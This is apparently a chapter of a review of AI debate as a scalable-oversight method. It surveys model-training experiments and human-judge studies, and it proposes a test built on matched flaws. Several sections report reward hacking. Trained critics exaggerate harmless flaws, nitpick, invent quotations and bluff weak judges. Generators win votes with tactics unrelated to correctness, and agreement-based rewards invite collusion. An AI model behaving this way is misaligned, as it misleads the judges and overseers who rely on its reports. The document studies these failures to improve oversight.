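The experiment is better evidence for allowing a critic to concede than for dropping opposed rewards, because Jiang and colleagues did not train or reward the models under either method. They only changed the instructions and assumed both models would try to find the truth. The stance rule would also let a critic concede, while still rewarding it for objecting when the answer is wrong.

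Rewarding agreement would be riskier. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and where Jiang and colleagues report the judge's response, the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Most of the judge's errors must therefore have come from the models agreeing on a wrong answer. If both models earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their answer, they would need only to agree, which is the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared when they considered dropping the contest.

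## What critics learn when they are trained to win

Under a constant-sum reward, a critic that has found only a harmless flaw in a right answer gets the most reward by exaggerating it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained critics on competition-style mathematics, and the critics learned to do this, although they often failed to persuade the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had earlier trained debaters with assigned sides on reading-comprehension questions. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but they found no such gain from training consultants.

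### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both generator and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. At the start, the larger model solved slightly fewer of the problems than the judge could, but it soon overtook the judge. Each debate went as follows:

1. The generator reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
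2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

For comparison, they also trained one generator without a critic and another whose reward depended on matching the known answer. In the other runs, they used the known answers only for measurement.

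| Reward during training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Match with the known answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They warn that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

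The researchers consider a two-point gain less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A supervisor without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. In the notation used for macro-F1, with A and D for the two kinds of correct verdict and B and C for false acceptances and false rejections, it is

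(AD − BC) / √[(A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C)].

The judge in the macro-F1 example, which accepts 65 of 70 right answers and rejects 20 of 30 wrong ones, has a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.63. If a generator misleads it into accepting ten more wrong answers, the coefficient falls to 0.34. If a critic misleads it into rejecting ten more right answers, the coefficient falls to 0.43. The coefficient therefore falls under both kinds of judge hacking, but it doesn't show how many right answers the judge rejected over a harmless flaw.

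Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The generator learned to win votes with tactics unrelated to the mathematics, and one of them appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Generators trained against a critic did not use these tactics late in training, though they still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

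### Reward overrode the critic's instructions

By default, Kenton and colleagues called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm right answers and report only errors that changed the outcome. They also tried instructions that suited the reward better, telling the critic that if it could not find an error, it should direct the judge to the part that most needed checking instead of calling the solution correct.

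The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. Critics under both sets of instructions eventually learned the same behaviour.

The eight votes help to explain why. If a critic confirms a right answer and all eight votes are to accept it, the critic earns 0. If it complains about the wording of the problem and sways one vote, it earns 0.125, even though the other seven are still to accept the answer. Averaging the votes gives a smoother training signal, but it also rewards the critic for raising doubts that don't change the verdict. If the reward depended only on the majority, a complaint that swayed one vote would earn nothing. But a critic that found a decisive flaw and won only three of the eight votes would also earn nothing, so it would have less to learn from.

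Critics developed two main strategies. They pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or claims it had not justified, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. They also nitpicked ambiguities in the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The nitpicks sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

The objections about skipped steps are harder to assess. They were true, and a skipped step can hide a decisive error. But a generator can skip a step and still get the right answer, and a judge who then votes against it commits a false rejection. Kenton and colleagues do not report how often these objections won against right answers, so it is unclear how much harmless flaws hurt the generator's results.

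In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues defend the one-sided critic and compare it to a defence attorney, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the generator's first response, so they mostly don't mind what the critic says, even if it lies, as long as the generator's answers improve. They were still disappointed by their critics, which pointed out specific mistakes but also made many superficial attempts to pressure the judge.

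Kenton and colleagues told two models to behave badly, and each kept doing so only if it won votes. The generator, told to give wrong answers, learned to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy. But a critic told to mislead a weakened version of the judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge kept believing them.

### How the judge handled two critiques

Two of the published debates show how the judge reasoned about a critic's objection. In one, the problem gives two sums that add up to 8 and asks for their smallest possible product. The generator showed that the first sum must be at least about 3.62, assumed it could equal that minimum, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic objected that no allowed values of the variables make the sum that small. The critic was right, and the flaw made the generator's answer wrong, since the smallest possible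 product is about 15.97.

The judge confirmed the objection and rejected the answer without finding the right value. Its reasoning was that "If a step is incorrect, the entire solution derived from it is incorrect." That principle gave the right verdict here, but it would also lead the judge to reject the right answers in cases (b) and (c) of the prime-counting example.

The judge could have reached the same verdict for a better reason. The product is 15.86 only if one of the two sums is about 3.62, and neither can be, so 15.86 can't be the minimum. This argument shows that the flaw is decisive without deriving the right answer, although a judge often can't avoid deriving it once it has found a flaw.

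In the other debate, the generator correctly found the two values of x, 64 and 1/4, for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the generator had handled the case of a zero first term inconsistently and had not ruled out other solutions. The judge rechecked the algebra, found the objection groundless and accepted the answer.

The critic missed a better minor objection. When x is 1/4, the three terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some definitions of a geometric sequence exclude zeros. A judge can't settle such an objection by checking the algebra, because it depends on which definition was intended.

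### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Accuracy collapsed during training. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will usually learn to hack the judge in this kind of training unless the designer restrains them. They also point out that the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its critique to the solution, whereas the generator must write a solution that withstands any critique.

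Runs that limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words had similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable. A critic that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

The limit reduces padding but doesn't separate decisive flaws from harmless ones. "9 is not prime" takes four words whether it is decisive, as in case (a), or not, as in case (c). A subtle decisive error may need far more than 150 words to explain, so a tight limit could favour small flaws that can be stated briefly. Results were similar at the three limits, which gives no sign of this effect, but it might appear on problems that take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, and they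 want less restrictive ways to balance the game.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. They then compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the generator.

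Each added turn kept the judge reliable for longer and improved the generator's accuracy. With a rebuttal, the generator trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained under the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal under the normal judge did not help. Elasky and colleagues had found that later speeches hardly changed a judge's verdicts, but rebuttals may matter more in training, where a critic has time to learn which false claims persuade the judge.

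The weakened judge was easy to sway, and its critics relied mostly on bluffing. They made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. When they did raise a real flaw, it was nearly always a copying mistake. In one published debate with a rebuttal, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error. The derivative was correct. The generator replied that it was standard, and the judge accepted the right answer.

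In the rebuttal, the generator learned to answer the critic with emphatic and accusatory language of its own. Kenton and colleagues call the better judgments a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say neither side's later turns were what they had hoped for.

### Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth

Critics might nitpick because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. To test this, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train two critics on solutions from a fixed generator. They rewarded one critic for classifying each solution correctly. They rewarded the other only when the judge reached the correct verdict, so the second critic had to defend right answers and attack wrong ones.

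The critic that only had to classify answers as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but the one that had to convince the judge improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to sway from its initial view.

This matters for proposals to replace constant-sum reward with a reward for honesty. Even a critic that is rewarded for telling the judge "this flaw is harmless, accept the answer" must learn to convince the judge. But the two rewards aren't directly comparable, and Kenton and colleagues did not examine these critics' arguments in detail, so the results don't show whether harmless flaws contributed to the difficulty.

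### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a different outcome for the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as generator and critic on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The generator's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But in the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it contained an error.

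A generator can improve under such a judge because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a right answer gets 0.5 more reward on average. If a harsh critic lowers those figures to 30% and 5%, the judge rejects most right answers, but a right answer still gets 0.25 more reward on average than a wrong one. The difference disappears only if the critic's attacks lead the judge to accept right and wrong answers equally often.

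The same calculation applies to harmless flaws. If the critic can find one in every solution and the judge always counts it against the generator, right and wrong answers lose equally, and training no longer rewards right answers over wrong ones. Training can still work, even with a judge who is often unfair, if wrong answers tend to have more flaws or flaws that are easier to demonstrate.

Kenton and colleagues stress that their task was harder. The other team's Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Their own model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all the parameters.

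These differences could explain the results, but nobody has tested them one at a time. Critique length is another possible explanation. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and their critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no length limit. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The Qwen results come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that critics can learn this behaviour than of how often they will.

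### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results as judge. To imitate training without training any models, they then selected the outputs that did best with the judge, a method called best-of-n.

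To apply it, one draws n outputs at random from a pool of N and keeps the one with the highest score. If the outputs are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one ranked k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50, the best output has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. The critic's best output is the critique that most lowers the judge's score for the solution. By changing n for only one role, the team could make either the generator or the critic more competitive without changing the other.

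The experiments used 28 questions drawn from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in Lean). On the programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy without a critic, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programs and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques barely changed the generator's average accuracy on any task.

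The average hides variation among the ten programming questions. On five, stronger selection of critiques helped because the selected critiques were more likely to give a specific input that made the program fail. On one, it hurt because even the best critics could not find such an input, so selection could only favour critiques that sounded more convincing.

One of the winning critiques identified a real and decisive failure in a program but gave the wrong correction. The program was meant to compute how many random moves, on average, it takes to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, it gave 6. A weaker critique treated 6 as correct, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The winning critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, because it takes one move to reach a neighbour and then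 four on average to get from there to the other.

Arcadia Alignment told its critics never to concede and, to save money, gave them no private reasoning. The critics therefore often listed several supposed flaws, found that they were not flaws, and only then reached a real one. By that point, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that pads its report with invented or trivial flaws can make the judge less likely to believe it when it finds a decisive one.

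According to a follow-up comment on the results, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming questions with a rebuttal. This suggests that averaging could protect right answers that have a harmless flaw. If one critique in ten exaggerates the flaw, it gets a tenth of the weight in an average over ten critiques, but all the weight when the most damaging critique is picked. However, averaging would also dilute the one critique in ten that finds a decisive flaw.

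Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than no critic, and they call joint training essential. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-n selects among answers to one question at a time, so the generator can't learn a trick that works against the same critic on every question. In real training the generator can learn such a trick, and a critic that never changes can't respond. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and says that its samples could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from stronger critics.

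### Constant-sum reward and the soundness of arguments

None of these experiments shows that constant-sum reward is the best choice. Kenton and colleagues compared it mainly with having no critic. They mention preliminary runs that allowed draws, which did no better than having no critic, but their full experiment did not compare constant-sum reward with a reward for severity or for an honest concession. Their results do show that opposed rewards can improve a generator, even though they teach the critic to nitpick, as long as the judge can resist most of the nitpicking. If the judge can't resist it, the critic's best strategy is to bluff.

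Final-answer accuracy also does not show whether the generator's arguments became sounder, because a solution whose errors cancel, as in case (c), counts as a success. Accuracy could have risen from 72.6% to 74.7% while the arguments got better, got worse or stayed the same. Guo and colleagues found unsound arguments behind right answers, which suggests that training on known answers has the same limitation.

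Critics that attack skipped steps could push a generator towards more complete arguments, since it loses votes for a gap even when the answer is right. They could also push it towards writing fewer steps for a critic to attack. Kenton and colleagues did not measure either effect. They keep the generator's solution and discard the critique after training, so a user would have to rely on that solution without a critic's help. Mathematicians could test whether debate training makes solutions more trustworthy by grading a sample that reach the right answer, from generators trained with and without a critic, and marking each flaw and whether it breaks the argument.

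## How well human judges do

The judges in the training experiments were language models, but Irving and colleagues designed debate for a human judge. Experiments with people have mostly measured whether the judge reaches the right answer, and they provide much less evidence about how the judge treats each flaw.

### A target of 90% in ten minutes

In their 2019 debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

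The team's original, more modest plan was to show transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: an easier one in which judges saw no arguments, and a harder one in which they read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

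A short run of debates is also enough to show that a procedure falls well short of a high accuracy target. Judges who are right only 70% of the time would have less than a 4% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 debates right.

The team struggled to find physics questions that attentive judges often get wrong but debaters reliably get right. When the team tried to build a dishonest case for several promising questions, they proved ambiguous because a reasonable argument supported the supposedly wrong answer. A judge who sides with the "dishonest" debater on such a question may not have made a mistake.

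Barnes and colleagues mainly describe failures in which a dishonest debater kept the judge's attention away from a decisive flaw. They do not establish how often judges turned against an honest debater over a harmless mistake.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

The experiments of the next few years are now mainly of historical interest because they used much weaker models or human debaters. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. People who notice more flaws may also reject more good answers, so this result doesn't show that critiques improve their verdicts.

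Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two experiments in the same year, one with single-turn debates and one with two-turn debates. Judges answered hard questions about a long passage without full access to it. Debate did not make them more accurate in either experiment.

Later results with longer debates were better. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar setup in 2024, with language models as debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert human judges in that experiment reached up to 88% accuracy.

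The overall accuracy of 88% is close to the OpenAI target, but the result is hard to apply to other tasks because the passage was hidden from the judge. A debater who quotes the passage gives the judge new information, so the judge may become more accurate without getting better at assessing arguments. In a mathematics debate, by contrast, the judge can already see the whole solution. The overall figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining errors came from giving too much weight to harmless flaws, missing decisive ones or trusting the wrong debater.

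### One adviser who is usually right

People who use an AI system often know that it is usually right, which gives them a reason to defer to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects oversight. They gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could revise their answer. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

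The researchers first asked the model each question directly, then chose questions so that its answer was right for exactly three of the four that each participant received. Half the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers.

The published figures also allow a rough split by type of error. Each person had one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got it right. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. If undecided people are counted as wrong, participants accepted about 63% of the model's wrong answers and rejected about 18% of its right ones.

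Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which a participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong:

- In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or did both.
- In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.
- In six, the participant learned nothing useful.
- In four, the participant seems to have chosen the opposite of what they meant.
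- In the other two, one participant already knew the answer and one broke the rules by looking it up.

So only 56% of these right verdicts came from successful questioning.

People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. But the researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, and overall accuracy did not clearly improve (73% against 69%). Their final probabilities were also slightly less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better). An opposing argument can make judges more sceptical of a model without making them much better at telling when it is wrong.

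In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to research the answers. After researching, both groups were more confident in the answers, even when they were wrong. Telling judges to check a claim is therefore not enough if they mostly find material that seems to confirm it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a chat model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the judge can.

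Neither of the new studies separated decisive flaws from harmless ones. A participant who caught the model contradicting itself might have found a decisive error or a minor one on a side point, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They had to decide whether the claims were true. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Each task took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

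Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The next table splits the consultancy sessions by who was right at the start.

| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

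The most worrying result is in the third row, where judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time after hearing one side argue against it. They were more willing to change their minds when the consultant was right (second row), so they were still using some judgment.

Across all four rows, judges accepted about 63% of the wrong positions that consultants argued for and rejected about 16% of the right ones. These rates are very close to those in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, though the match may be a coincidence because the tasks and advisers were different. Both experiments found many more false acceptances than false rejections.

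Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who were right at first but not very confident, 41% switched to the wrong answer after consultancy and 12% after debate. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves at similar rates under both protocols. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

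These debates show little about how judges respond to a flaw in an argument. Two AI models that classified the persuasion strategies agreed that debaters used conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%, so the judges were mostly weighing one source against another. Rahman and colleagues did not measure whether a true but minor criticism changed a verdict, or how carefully judges checked what they heard.

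### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects on which most people have weaker opinions, such as mirror life, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, 507 people each chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

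| What judges did | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | | |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nearly five times as many judges moved towards the truth as away from it. Consultancy had no such effect (p = 1.0), although it raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%.

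With 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

#### The claim that the benefit transfers

In the third row, judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another. Their final accuracy was 58.4% (confidence interval 49% to 67%), which was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to the second subtopic, but these data do not establish that.

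They also point out that the two debate groups ended with nearly the same accuracy. But the confidence interval for the difference is about 28 points wide, so debate could have helped substantially on the debated question and not at all on the new one. A group that answered the new question without reading any debate would give a better comparison.

#### Confidence and voting

Judges' confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and deliberation data, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident judgments made up only 27.6% of the total, and their accuracy was still well below the OpenAI target.

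The researchers also grouped judges in threes and counted the majority's choice. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more. Three independent judges who are each right 58% to 59% of the time would reach about 62.5% by majority vote. At that rate, it would take more than 50 independent judges to reach 90%. In practice the judges would not be fully independent, because they would all have read the same misleading argument. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

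#### A slip in a winning argument

One published debate contains the kind of flaw that this experiment could not measure. The statement marked correct was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited the existing market. The other was that the country funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

The debater for the first statement said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that a ban in 1973 constrained "a functioning market". By those dates, Concorde was not yet in commercial service when the ban began. This inconsistency weakens the argument about the market, but it doesn't support the opponent's claim that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. A judge who notices it has to decide how much it matters, as in the prime-counting cases.

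Carro and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and changes of mind, which cannot show whether judges noticed the slip or how they interpreted it. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them. Some statements marked as right may therefore also contain slips, and the phrase about an existing market may be one.

### People judging critiques of critiques

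A judge who cannot assess an answer might still be able to assess a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates, most of whom worked full-time as data annotators. For each multiple-choice question:

1. Two people answer the question and explain their reasoning.
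2. A critic reads both responses and gives an answer, with reasons.
3. Another person reads the two responses and two critiques of them, and gives an answer. This is a critique of critiques.
4. In some tasks, a further person also reads two critiques of critiques. This is a third-order critique.

Nobody had to defend a wrong answer, and a critic could reject both responses. Annotators had up to 20 minutes for each stage. In a second set of experiments, a Qwen model wrote every stage except the last, which a person wrote.

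| Task and author of the earlier stages | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| English reading, people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
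| Harder English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The result in the first row exceeds 90%, but the conditions were much easier than those Barnes and colleagues had in mind. The annotators could solve two-thirds of these problems alone, they took about 15 minutes at each stage, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

Some of the gain also comes from having more people look at each question. In school mathematics, a critique of critiques was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a majority vote among five independent answers, which takes about as much work, so reading the earlier reasoning helped. In English reading, however, a majority vote among three ordinary critiques did about as well as a critique of critiques (60.8% against 60.9%).

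The evidence that higher-order critiques help is weak when an AI model writes the earlier stages. Third-order critiques scored below second-order ones in three of the four settings. Each task had only 64 questions, so the drops amount to between one and three questions, and the one increase amounts to five. People usually did better than the last AI stage they had read, with results ranging from 1.6 points worse to 8.6 points better.

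Wen and colleagues also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This leaves out the cases in which a supervisor most needs help. When every response gives the same wrong answer, a judge can't use disagreements between them to decide where to look.

Under the instructions for annotators, a critique should put errors that affect the final judgment first and may leave out minor ones. One model answer illustrates this with an exam question that asked which of four options did not illustrate the value of passing on traditional crafts. A response picked the right option but, while discussing another, wrongly joined two remarks from different paragraphs. The sample critique points out the mistake, finds better evidence in the passage and keeps the answer.

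That is a good way to handle a repairable flaw, but the example shows only what Wen and colleagues asked for. They measured accuracy, time and confidence, but did not count how often annotators dismissed a decisive error as minor or changed a right answer because of a minor one.

### A test with matched flaws

None of these recent experiments showed judges flaws that experts had already sorted by whether they made the answer wrong. A test could do this using matched versions of the same answers. The prime-counting cases are already matched this way. Cases (a) and (c) share one true objection, (b) and (d) share another, and (e) adds a false one.

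The real questions would have to be harder. Judges should be unable to solve them in ten minutes, but able to check any single step. The test could run as follows:

1. Experts write a sound solution to each question and agree on the right answer.
2. They make a version for each of the five cases. For the argument-breaking version, they insert a second error that cancels the first. Other experts read every version to the end to look for unintended flaws.
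3. The researchers write one short critique for each version, keeping length and tone the same throughout.
4. Each judge sees a mixture of cases in random order, but only one version of any question. Other judges see the same solutions without a critique.
5. The judge states how likely the final answer is to be right, and then accepts or rejects it.
6. Only after the verdict does the judge say whether the reported flaw is real and whether it makes the answer wrong.

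The questions in the last step could prompt judges to check more carefully on later problems. A separate group should therefore give verdicts only.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* offers a precedent for much of this format.

In that 2026 study, people decided whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, either alone or with an AI system that flagged possible problems. Each person reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, which gave 204 reviews in each group. When time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A test in which people judge flaws should record unfinished verdicts separately, because this rule would wrongly count them as acceptances.

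#### Telling different judges apart

The pattern of verdicts across the five cases would show what a judge is doing with the critiques.

| Judge's habit | (a) Decisive | (b) Repairable | (c) Argument-breaking | (d) Harmless, but answer wrong | (e) Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critic | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Believes the critic | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
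| Rejects if the flaw is real | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Corrects the step and recalculates | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Works out the right answer | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

If the five cases were equally common, three different kinds of judge would each be right 60% of the time. In five verdicts, a judge who ignores the critic would make two false acceptances, one who rejects every answer with a real flaw would make two false rejections, and one who corrects the step and recalculates would make one of each. Because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these judges, the researchers should report false acceptances for (a) and (d), and false rejections for (b), (c) and (e), separately for each case.

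They should also subtract the error rate without a critique. If 20% of judges reject the solution in case (b) when they read it alone and 35% reject it after reading the critique, the critique accounts for 15 percentage points of false rejection. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take about 140 verdicts with the critique and 140 without. All five cases would take about 1,400 verdicts, or nearly 120 people judging 12 answers each. The real number would probably be higher, because verdicts by the same person or on the same question are not independent.

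The follow-up questions help explain individual errors. A judge who rejects the answer in case (e) and says the flaw is real has believed a false claim. A judge who rejects the answer in case (b) because the flaw "makes the answer wrong" has given a real flaw too much weight. A judge who accepts the answer in case (a) may have missed the flaw, or recognised it and thought it harmless.

Case (c) needs an extra option that lets judges say the argument does not support the answer without saying the answer is wrong. Otherwise the test would count reasonable doubt as a mistake.

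Once the basic test works, the researchers could vary how the critic describes the flaw. The critic would tell every judge that 9 is not even, but would call this a minor slip to half of them and a fatal error to the other half. The difference in false rejections between the two groups would show how much a critic gains by exaggerating. Another version could let the generator reply, which should matter most in case (c).

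The results would also suggest how to help judges. If judges reject the answers in (b) and (c) but accept the one in (e), they are checking the critic's claims but overestimating their importance, so clearer instructions about what depends on the faulty step might help. If they reject the answer in (e) almost as often, they need help checking whether the flaw exists before advice about its importance can do much good.
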